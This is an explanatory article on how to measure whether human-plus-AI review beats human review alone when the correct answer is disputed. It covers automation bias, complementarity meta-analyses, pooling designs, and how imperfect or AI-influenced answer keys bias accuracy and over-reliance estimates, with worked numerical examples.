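# Measuring whether human and AI review together beats human review alone when the right answer is disputed

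## What is compared, and why the right answer can be in dispute

Many organisations now divide the checking of individual cases between people and artificial intelligence (AI). A platform may check whether a post breaks its rules or whether an account belongs to a child, and a hospital may check whether an X-ray shows a tumour. Hybrid review means any arrangement in which people and an AI both contribute to the decision on a case. Those who run such systems often claim that hybrid review is more accurate than review by people alone. Testing this claim requires counting how many decisions are correct with the AI and without it, but for many of these cases nobody knows which decision is correct.

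In an invented example, an Instagram user gave a birth date that makes them 19, but another user has reported the account as a child's. One photo shows a cake with the number 12 on it, and a comment mentions sixth grade. Meta, which owns Instagram, requires users to be at least 13. Its *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes how Meta's AI searches profiles for such clues, including birthday celebrations, school grades and visual cues in photos. Meta deactivates an account that it thinks may be underage and deletes it unless the holder proves their age. When users report an account, AI models supplement the human reviewers, and Meta states that in its own testing this was more accurate than human review alone.

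Suppose an assisted reviewer, who sees the AI's output ("probably under 13"), closes the account, while an unassisted reviewer, who sees only the profile, leaves it open. To score them, an evaluator needs an answer key, which is the set of labels used to mark decisions right or wrong. Medicine calls this a reference standard, and machine learning calls it gold labels or ground truth. If the holder sends in a passport, the key for this account is about as reliable as a key can be. If the holder gives up and opens another account, the company has no passport and may ask senior staff to label the original account instead.

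The answer key is independent only if the senior staff who set it saw neither the AI's output nor the decisions under test. If they saw the AI's "probably under 13" on their screens, the evaluation is circular, because it scores the AI, or people it helped, against labels the AI influenced. Scoring an AI against the labels it was trained on is also circular. In either case, the assisted reviewer may be marked correct simply for agreeing with the source of the key.

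### Forms of hybrid review

In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) trace most human–AI teams to three basic workflows: a person decides with the AI's help, a rule combines the two judgements, or a system delegates each case to the person or the AI. In practice, it helps to treat AI screening with human confirmation as a separate workflow.

Showing the AI's output to a reviewer is by far the most studied of these. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious spot, then makes the decision. The known hazard is automation bias, which means giving an automated output more weight than it deserves, either by accepting its errors or by missing what it missed. Researchers also speak of over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). Telling which of the two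 has happened requires an answer key. Deference measures only how far a reviewer moves towards the AI's output, whether that output is right or wrong. Researchers can measure it without a key by recording the reviewer's decision before and after the output appears.

Routing sends each case either to the AI or to a person, usually based on the AI's confidence. On large platforms, for example, a model removes plainly prohibited content and people review the ambiguous posts. Nalisnick and colleagues' ideal rule sends a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right than the most probable label, given the information available to the model. Estimating how often the person is right requires past human decisions with correct answers attached, so disputed answers weaken the routing as well as the evaluation. A more fundamental problem is that people often beat a model because they have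 information it lacks, such as a doctor's knowledge of a patient she has treated for years. Nalisnick and colleagues show that because the routing system lacks this information too, it will probably keep misjudging which cases to hand over. Routing also raises reviewers' error rate per post when they receive only the ambiguous ones, even if their judgment is no worse than before. A fair comparison therefore has to cover every case, including those the AI settled.

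In screening with human confirmation, the AI checks every case and sends the suspicious ones to a person, who confirms or rejects each. The person can correct false alarms but not missed cases, because they see only the cases the AI flags. An evaluator who checks only the confirmed cases will not find the missed ones either.

In pooling, people and the AI assess the same case without seeing each other's answers. A vote or a weighted score then combines the answers, or another person settles disagreements. Astronomers have found supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications with a neural network's.

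### Better than people, or better than both

The gain over humans alone is the accuracy of hybrid review minus the accuracy of unassisted reviewers. Complementarity is a harder test because hybrid review must beat both the unassisted reviewers and the AI working alone. Hybrid review can therefore improve on humans alone and still fail the complementarity test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows this. The experimenters gave people from one participant pool several tasks, keeping the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks.

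| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over humans alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The gain was larger for the hotel reviews, but there the AI alone got more right than people and the AI did together. In the bird task, people and the AI each contributed something the other lacked. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI, though the experiment did not test this.

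The gain over humans alone is still useful. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and a hospital that must have a doctor sign every report wants to know whether the software helps the doctor. An organisation that is free to automate fully also needs the AI-alone figure. Without it, a company can correctly report a 14-point improvement over humans alone and not learn that the AI would do four points better without the human reviewers.

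### Three kinds of disputed answer

Every figure in that table depends on an answer key that somebody accepted. The key can fail in quite different ways for the cases that platforms and hospitals handle.

Age is a hidden fact. The holder of the invented account has a birth date, which is recorded in some registry but not available to the platform. Looking harder at the profile may not help because, as eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* points out, the person in a photo may not be the account holder. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that 54% of social media users aged 8 to 12 went online through an account belonging to a parent or carer. A reviewer and an AI could correctly agree that the photo shows a 12-year-old and still be wrong about whose account it is.

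Researchers find out only later, and only in some cases, whether a woman has cancer. If a radiologist calls her back and a surgeon takes a biopsy, they know soon. If the radiologist sends her home, they know only if a tumour is found afterwards, and a slow-growing one may not be found before the study ends. The decision being tested therefore partly determines which cases get an answer.

Whether a post violates a policy is a matter of judgement. For example, people qualified to apply a platform's harassment rule must decide whether a sarcastic post breaks it, because no record or follow-up will reveal the answer. Sometimes qualified, independent judges cannot settle a case even after discussing it, and such a case is indeterminate. An evaluator who labels it "violation" or "no violation" anyway will mark somebody wrong for a defensible answer.

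Evaluators commonly measure agreement between judges with kappa, which corrects for chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one label is much more common than the other. Two moderators who each clear 90% of posts at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect, and kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Kappa measures only consistency, so two moderators who both copy the same AI will have a kappa of 1 even if the AI is wrong.

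### Whether every answer key is a construction

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth in a dataset is a human construction, whether it records a judgement or something like an age or a tumour. Somebody chose the instrument, the categories, the labellers and the way of settling their disagreements, and other choices would have produced other labels. They apply the argument to ground truths that come from direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowds and synthetic data.

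In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. They then sorted the same pixels into 5 coarser classes, trained again, and got 92%. Which answer key is right depends on whether the people choosing a rover's landing site need all 14 types or can work with 5. Another example is a widely used mushroom dataset, whose makers took their labels from a field guide and put every mushroom of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. This is sensible advice for foragers, but it means a classifier that labels one of those mushrooms edible is counted as wrong when nobody knows whether it is. The dataset also no longer shows which mushrooms were of unknown edibility.

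Radiologists disagree with each other, and the same radiologist may read the same image differently on another day, so even expert judgment does not provide a neutral answer key.

Some answer keys are better than others, even though people construct all of them. A child has an actual age, however it is recorded, and a birth certificate is a far better guide to it than five strangers guessing from a photo, even though a clerk filled in the certificate using categories that some office invented. Högberg and colleagues do not claim that all keys are equally good. They call reliability "situated", meaning that a key can be sound for one use and unsound for another, and they want researchers to build several keys for the same problem and compare the results on each. Their argument is strongest for policy violations, where no record like a birth certificate exists. Even there, a panel that applies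 a written rule without having seen the AI's output makes a better key than one hurried moderator who has seen it.

### What the experiments have found

Experiments on hybrid review take some answer key as given. Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. They drew 370 effect sizes from these experiments, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

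On average, the combinations did much better than humans alone (g = +0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of human or AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they showed no complementarity on average. As with the birds and the hotel reviews, the result depended on whether people or the AI were better alone. The combination beat both where people were better (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (−0.54).

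The results varied greatly between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the finding is about showing people an AI's output and has little bearing on routing or pooling. The studies also stop in mid-2023, which is a long time ago in this field.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) automated the exercise, using AI agents to find and read experiments, this time only those with generative AI. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The combination again did better than humans alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two (−0.35). Of 451 experiments that compared the combination with people alone, only 54 also tested the AI by itself. The project has a small problem of its own in establishing right answers. A second AI, from a different family of models,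 agreed with 90% of the first one's screening decisions, but the researchers warn that such agreement does not establish accuracy against an independent standard.

Individual studies do find complementarity. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and people with an AI improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. In medicine, however, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone in studies that tested clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together.

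The experiments may have given people no chance to get good at the task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave participants feedback by showing them the correct response after each case. Compared with the better of human or AI alone, the combination scored +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its output, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without, so explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether to believe them.

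Berger, Burton and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is tentative. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways. Disputed cases pose a more basic problem because feedback requires known answers. A radiologist can learn from biopsy results, but these arrive late and only for patients who had a biopsy. A moderator whose "correct answers" come from labels that the AI influenced will learn to agree with the AI.

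### Keeping the judgements apart

Pooling has produced more encouraging results. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had already made on an online platform. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each produced a ranked list of five diagnoses for the same cases. A formula then combined the physicians' and models' answers, giving a diagnosis a higher score if it ranked higher on a list and if its source had been accurate on a separate batch of cases. The physicians never saw the models' answers, so they could not defer to them.

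The mixed groups beat individual physicians, individual models, groups of physicians and groups of models, even though the five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians. Physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician still named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. The models' answers were much more similar to each other, especially when they were wrong, so a second model was a poorer safeguard than a physician.

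The answer key was unusually reliable because each case's author supplied the diagnosis and a board of licensed professionals vetted it before any user attempted the case. But these were tidy written cases that editors had chosen partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper bound on what is likely in clinical practice. The models are also old now.

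*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) directly compared pooling human and AI judgments with showing people the AI's advice. It reused ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin lesions, deepfakes and news headlines. In the pooling procedure, a person and an AI assess each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie, also without AI advice. Pooling was more accurate than showing advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

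A little arithmetic shows where the advantage comes from. Let people be right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and let their errors be independent. The tiebreaker procedure is then right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h).

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. With h and a both at 0.8, the total is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128, or about 90%. For a person who receives advice, the last two terms depend on how that person responds to advice that contradicts them. Across the ten datasets, people adopted correct opposing advice only 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. With those rates, the total in the same example is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.054, or about 82%, and rejecting correct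 advice (under-reliance) causes more errors than accepting wrong advice.

The actual advantage was smaller than eight points partly because errors are not independent. People tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI, and the tiebreaker rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time. The comparison also somewhat favors pooling, which used a second person in between a fifth and a half of the cases, while the advised reviewer worked alone. With hotel reviews, where unaided people were barely better than chance, some forms of advice with explanations did better.

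The tiebreaker procedure doesn't need an answer key, so a platform could use it on accounts whose holders never prove their age. But Berger and colleagues could measure its advantage only on cases that had an answer key. They knew which hotel reviews were fake because the dataset's creators had paid people to write them.

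## How an imperfect answer key distorts the comparison

Most answer keys are less reliable than the one for the hotel reviews. A key's mistakes cancel out of the comparison only if they affect assisted and unassisted reviewers equally. That depends on which cases the key gets wrong and how the AI changes people's decisions on those cases.

### The bias for a yes-or-no label

Take a label with two values, such as "under 13" and "13 or over", and suppose that every case has a true answer. The key is wrong on a share e of the cases. Let g₁ be the change that the AI's help makes to reviewers' true accuracy on the cases where the key is right, and g₂ the change on the cases where it is wrong. The true gain over humans alone is the average of the two, weighted by the number of cases:

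true gain = (1 − e)g₁ + e·g₂

With only two labels, a decision that differs from a wrong key must be right, and a decision that matches it must be wrong. On those cases the evaluator marks every right decision wrong and every wrong decision right, so an improvement counts as a decline of the same size:

measured gain = (1 − e)g₁ − e·g₂

The measured gain therefore exceeds the true gain by −2e·g₂. The evaluator cannot observe g₂ without knowing where the key is wrong.

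Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases, in which the key is wrong on 100.

| | Unassisted reviewers | Assisted reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right, of the 900 cases where the key is right | 780 | 800 |
| Truly right, of the 100 cases where the key is wrong | 70 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 85% | 83% |
| Marked right, of the 100 cases where the key is wrong | 30 | 70 |
| Measured accuracy | 81% | 87% |

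The evaluator would report a six-point improvement even though the AI had made the reviewers two points worse. With the AI's help, the reviewers made 20 more right decisions on the 900 cases where the key is right and 40 fewer on the 100 where it is wrong, perhaps because the AI had learned the key's mistakes. Scoring against the key counts those 40 additional mistakes as right decisions. The measured change has the wrong sign whenever the net change in right decisions, up or down, is larger on the cases where the key is wrong than on the others.

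The bias can also make the AI look worse than it is. If the 70 and the 30 in the second row are swapped, so that the assisted reviewers do better on the 100 cases, true accuracy rises from 81% without the AI to 87% with it, while measured accuracy falls from 85% to 83%. This could happen if the people who made the key make the same mistakes as the unassisted reviewers and the AI does not. A company that scores a very good AI against the labels of ordinary moderators may conclude that the AI is doing harm.

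### Independent and shared errors

Some errors in a key, such as a clerk's typing mistakes, are unrelated to the decisions under test. With these errors, the AI's help changes accuracy by the same amount g whether the key is right or wrong, so g₁ and g₂ both equal g and the measured gain is (1 − 2e)g. A key that is wrong on 10% of cases reduces a true gain of five points to a measured gain of four. The sign stays correct as long as the key is right on more than half the cases. But the smaller gain is harder to distinguish from chance, so at a 10% error rate the study needs roughly 50% more cases.

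The factor 1 − 2e applies to accuracy over all cases, and the distortion can be much larger for a rare label. Medical researchers usually report sensitivity, the share of truly positive cases that a test flags, and specificity, the share of truly negative cases that it clears. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to children, and that the key lists those 100 correctly but also wrongly lists 99 of the others. A reviewer who flags exactly the 100 children's accounts will appear to have caught only about half of the 199 on the key's list. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical case in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have a sensitivity of 67.1%.

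Independent errors are less common in medicine than shared ones, according to *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013). Tests and keys tend to fail on the same patients because mild or early disease is hard to detect by any method. In one of the paper's examples, 27 of 212 patients with severe coughs had whooping cough. Bacterial culture, the traditional key, detected eight of the 27, and a newer genetic test detected ten, so the genetic test's true sensitivity was 37%. It detected five of the eight infections that culture found but missed most of those that culture missed. An evaluator who relied on culture would therefore have put the genetic test's sensitivity at 62.5%.

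Errors that reviewers share with the answer key inflate their measured accuracy, but this does little harm to a comparison if both sides are inflated equally. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (2015) reports simulations in which two tests are scored against the same imperfect key. The difference between their sensitivities or specificities was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the key's and the other's were not. The same imbalance can easily arise between assisted and unassisted reviewers. If the AI learned from labels with the same mistakes as the key, people who see its output will pick up some of those mistakes, while people who don't see it will make their own.

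### When the AI helps to make the key

Epidemiologists call it incorporation bias when the test under study helps decide who counts as ill. This bias raises the test's measured sensitivity and specificity. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a blood test for acute heart failure in which two cardiologists decided which emergency patients had the condition. The cardiologists had seen the patients' chest X-rays but not the blood test results, and an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. As Kohn and colleagues point out, this shows only that heart size weighed heavily in the cardiologists' judgement.

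In hybrid review, the same mistake can make a useless AI look helpful. Suppose that on 100 of 1,000 accounts nobody can tell the holder's age from the profile, and the AI does no better than chance on them. The senior staff who make the key see the AI's answers and adopt them because they have no other evidence. The assisted reviewers do the same and match the key on all 100 accounts, while the unassisted reviewers guess and match it on about 50. If the two groups do equally well on the other 900, the comparison shows a gain of five percentage points when the true gain is zero.

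Hiding the AI's output from the people who make the key removes this bias, but can make the key less accurate if the output contains real information. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* (2014), a trial of two kinds of bowel scan, faced this problem because no single test settles the diagnosis. The panel deciding the diagnosis might give the scans too much weight if it saw them, but might misdiagnose patients if it didn't. The panel could have decided first without the scans and then again with them, but the paper describes this as impractical for such a large trial.

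An answer key can be independent and still be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of AI for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth, therefore distinguishes independence from accuracy. Experts can produce an independent key for an ordinary X-ray by reading a three-dimensional scan without seeing the X-ray, but such scans detect only 89% to 91% of the disease that tissue samples confirm.

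### When the truth emerges only for some cases

Partial verification occurs when a positive result makes a case more likely to get a definitive answer and the study counts only cases that got one. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 1,366 children who had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right abdomen was present in 96% of the children who had appendicitis and 95% of those who did not, which makes the pain look useless for diagnosis. But children without that pain rarely had surgery, so the study left out the healthy children whom doctors had rightly sent home because they didn't have it. This made specificity look far too low. The study also left out any children who had appendicitis without the pain and never had surgery, which made sensitivity look too high.

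In an extreme case, where only patients flagged by the reviewer get a biopsy and only biopsied patients are counted, every reviewer appears to detect 100% of cancers, with or without an AI, because missed cancers are never counted. A platform has the same problem if it asks for identification only after closing an account, and scores the reviewers who judge users' ages only on accounts whose holders send it. The platform learns about some of the adults whose accounts it closed by mistake, but nothing about the children whose accounts it left open.

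The verified cases can still be used for a narrower measure, the share of flagged patients who really are ill. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that this figure is unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets verified, but not if other information about the patient also influences the choice. Account holders decide for themselves whether to send in a passport, so a platform cannot assume that those who do are typical of everyone it flagged.

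Researchers often fill the gap by using a weaker key for the cases that the test cleared. In another of Kohn and colleagues' examples, the test was whether adults with injured elbows could straighten their arms. The researchers X-rayed all 647 who couldn't, but only 58 of the 311 who could. They followed up the other 253 to check for further elbow trouble. Based on the fractures found among the 58, Kohn and colleagues estimate that about six of the 253 had a fracture that the follow-up missed. The study would then have overstated both sensitivity and specificity, because it counted those patients as correctly cleared.

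### When only the disagreements are rechecked

An obvious way to repair a doubtful answer key is to recheck the cases where it disagrees with the test being evaluated. Laboratory researchers, who call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, had a good reason to try it. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, consider a genetic test for chlamydia that can detect infections that cell culture misses. Scoring the genetic test against culture counts those detections as false alarms, and a further test on the same specimens can correct those errors.

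The recheck favors the new test. If the further test supports the key, the new test's score stays the same, and if it supports the new test, the score goes up. Cases where the key and the new test are both wrong are never rechecked. Hawkins and colleagues show algebraically that the "resolved" sensitivity and specificity are always higher than the original figures.

In the 1,000 cases above, the assisted reviewers disagree with the key on 130. They are wrong on 100 of these and right on 30. If a faultless panel rechecks all 130, it corrects the key on the 30, and the assisted reviewers' measured accuracy rises from 87% to 90%, further from the true 83%. If the panel separately does the same for the unassisted reviewers, it corrects 70 labels and their score rises from 81% to 88%. The AI still appears to help, now by two points. The recheck removes the e·g₂ term and leaves (1 − e)g₁, because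 the panel never rechecks a case where the reviewer repeats the key's mistake. If the panel instead rechecked every case on which the two groups gave different answers, it would find the true two-point loss.

The practical harm of discrepant analysis is less clear. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that it usually overstates a test's performance, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a systematic review, notes that it is typically not recommended. But for chlamydia, Green and colleagues found that the bias in specificity was small and generally less than with culture alone. The estimate of sensitivity depended heavily on whether culture ever gives a false positive. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that either the original or the resolved figures may be closer to the truth, depending on circumstances.

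*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) applies the procedure outside medicine. A language model labelled 600 invented office tasks with the permissions an AI agent would need for each, such as reading a database or sending external email. One expert relabelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's labels, which gave 688 yes-or-no decisions to compare. The expert and the model disagreed on 20. The same expert then reviewed those 20 with the model's justifications, attributed ten to human error and eight to the model, and judged two ambiguous. After this review, kappa rose from 0.917 to 0.967.

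The first pass was properly blind, and the ten human errors are a good reason not to treat one expert's labels as the truth. The rise in kappa is much weaker evidence. The review could only turn disagreements into agreements or drop them from the count, because nobody rechecked the 668 decisions on which the expert and the model agreed. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of shared mistakes would be about 0.1 (10 × 8 / 688). But if both misread the same vague line of the company's policy, they could share many mistakes that the review could not find. Noyan acknowledges the risk of bias when one person both labels and adjudicates, and has released the log of disagreements for others to check.

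The same dataset also has a vaguer label for how sensitive a task's data is. The expert and the model agreed on this label for only 60% of the 60 tasks. When the expert reviewed the 24 disagreements, they upheld the human label in 17 cases and the model's in six, and one was ambiguous. Although the expert upheld most of the human labels, scoring the model against the reviewed labels would raise its agreement from 60% to 71%. Noyan left this label out of the evaluation because it was too subjective.

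### Why measured over-reliance inherits the key's errors

An evaluator who counts cases of over-reliance uses the answer key to determine when the AI was wrong. If a case has two possible labels and the key gives the wrong one, the evaluator will also misjudge whether the AI was right. Every decision to follow the AI on that case is then misclassified, with over-reliance counted as appropriate reliance or the reverse. Every decision to reject the AI is also misclassified, with under-reliance counted as justified scepticism or the reverse.

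Suppose that in the example of 1,000 cases the AI gave the key's wrong answer on all 100 cases where the key is wrong. The assisted reviewers followed the AI on 70 of them. This was over-reliance, but the evaluator records it as good use of the AI and records the 30 correct rejections as under-reliance. A manager who read these figures might well tell the reviewers to trust the AI more.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, measured how much the choice of answer key matters. They had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public dataset, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. Over-reliance made up 15.6% of the assisted decisions when they were scored against the dataset's labels, and 7.8% when they were scored against a panel of one radiologist and two trainees who had seen neither those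 labels nor the AI's output.

Part of the drop came from leaving out 23 images that the panel considered indeterminate. On the remaining 27, the over-reliance rate was 11.4% under the dataset's labels. The rest of the drop came from just five images, which were labelled healthy in the dataset but which the panel judged arthritic. The AI had classified three of these as arthritic, so 101 decisions to follow it changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. It had classified the other two as healthy, so 51 decisions changed in the opposite direction. The students' decisions were the same under both sets of labels, but the number counted as over-reliance fell by 50 out of 1,377, or 3.6 percentage points.

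Even the type of over-reliance depended on how Baltay and colleagues classified the indeterminate images. When they counted them as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases of over-reliance were accepted false alarms, and when they counted them as arthritic, all 533 were accepted missed diagnoses. They therefore don't treat the type of over-reliance as a finding about the students. They also can't say that the panel's labels are closer to the truth than the dataset's, because the panel members often disagreed before they conferred (kappa 0.38 on the yes-or-no question). The students' deference to the AI would have been the same under either key.

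### When a flawed key does no harm

Because g₂ cannot be lower than −1, the measured gain can exceed the true gain by at most 2e. A measured gain larger than 2e must therefore reflect some real improvement, apart from chance. For the 14-point gain on hotel reviews, this means that some of the gain would be real if the key was wrong on fewer than 7% of the reviews, whichever reviews those were. Errors in the key could account for the entire six-point gain in the invented example, because with e at 10% the bias could be as large as 20 points. Using this rule requires a believable upper limit for e, which may be hard to get for disputed cases.

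The measured gain equals the true gain if the AI's help doesn't change accuracy on the cases where the key is wrong. If the key's errors are independent of the decisions, the measured gain is smaller than the true gain. A positive result can then still be valid, but a failure to find any gain may be due to errors in the key.

A biased key can also support a conclusion that goes against its bias. Kohn and colleagues mention a study of X-rays for detecting faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The key was the neurosurgeon's final diagnosis, which relied partly on the X-rays and so should have made them look more accurate than they were. The X-rays still missed too many faults, so doctors can safely conclude that a normal X-ray does not rule one out. Similarly, if the AI helped to make the key and assisted reviewers still do no better than unassisted ones, the AI is probably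 not improving their accuracy.

Some claims are only about agreement with the label. The review of dental AI accepts experts' marks on an X-ray as an adequate key for testing whether a model finds dark areas around the roots on that X-ray, but not for testing whether it detects the disease. Likewise, a platform can report that its reviewers agree with its policy team more often when they use an AI. To call those reviewers more accurate, it also needs evidence that the policy team is right.

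## Experiments that score the same work against different answer keys

When a policy team sees an AI's suggestions while labelling posts, how far its labels favour the AI depends first on how readily the team defers to those suggestions. Several experiments have measured this deference, and a few then scored the same labels or decisions against two answer keys.

### Who accepts a wrong suggestion

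Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on such tables, to control which ones were wrong. Experts had worked out the right figures for an earlier study.

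The experiment randomly varied three things. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some workers had to type in the correct figure when they rejected one, and others did not. Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, where every worker saw four wrong suggestions and three correct ones.

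Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a clear difference. The typing requirement made people defer more, accepting more suggestions, including correct ones. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so accuracy hardly changed, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. A regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics showed no difference. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Beck and colleagues report the additional missed errors but not the drop in false alarms.

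A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with favourable attitudes overlooked more errors, while sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may be poor at spotting errors in its output.

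The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the result. The task also favoured sceptical people, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If the AI were right nine times in ten, rejecting its suggestions just as readily could lose more correct answers than it saves.

Workers caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. For one table, only 21% of workers accepted the correct suggestion, which took knowledge of two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to confirm. Since every worker saw suggestions, the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better alone.

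### Grading an AI against people who saw its answers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a labelling task for which no expert had worked out the right answers. They used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York in 2022, in which residents talked about COVID-19 vaccines and the help they had received. A codebook offered 20 labels under seven themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or Skepticism", and a quote could have several labels or none. The 410 online workers made more than 7,000 annotations, and each worker took part in only one condition. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

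The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4 below the quote, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from an AI. A fourth group saw the suggested labels highlighted in the form itself. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-list test with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 quotes from similar conversations in Boston.

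Without suggestions, the crowd's majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. With GPT-4's suggestions in view, it chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the form highlighted the suggestions. Workers took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though the assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers.

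Schroeder and colleagues then graded the AI using each crowd's labels as the answer key. The usual score for this kind of labelling is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the AI's labels that are in the key, and recall (R) is the share of the key's labels that the AI found. F1 equals 2PR / (P + R), so it is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18.

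GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 labels was .47 against the unassisted crowd's labels and .79 against the labels of the crowd that had seen GPT-4's list. Llama's also rose, from .44 to .79. GPT-4 had labelled each quote only once, so its whole increase came from changing the answer key. For remarks about life after the pandemic, GPT-4 scored .81 under both keys. For health education and support from community organisations, its score rose from .20 to .76.

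The choice of key would also change an analyst's conclusions about the New Yorkers. The unassisted crowd found four quotes in which someone based a health decision on data, which made this the rarest of three personal motives in the codebook. The crowd that saw GPT-4's list found 19, the same number it found for wanting to get back to normal.

### Correcting a noisy crowd or anchoring it

The suggestions may have corrected errors in the crowd workers' labels. Choosing among 20 labels for rambling speech is difficult, and in a pilot the workers' agreement was low to medium, depending on the label. The codebook may not have helped, since the printed version illustrates fear of the virus with a sentence about a church finding someone childcare. A list of suggestions could remind workers of labels they would otherwise overlook. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling what a text reveals about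 its speaker, reports that a language model found several examples that people had missed. One was the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which counted as a sign of a vegetarian speaker.

Alternatively, the suggestions may have anchored the workers, who settled for a plausible label because it was in front of them. The highlighted form offered the same suggestions as the lists but produced the most unanimous agreement with GPT-4, which gives this explanation some support. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 may have understood some labels, such as "health education and support", differently from the workers. If so, the assisted workers adopted GPT-4's interpretation of the label, and they would not have reached the same answers by applying their own interpretation more carefully.

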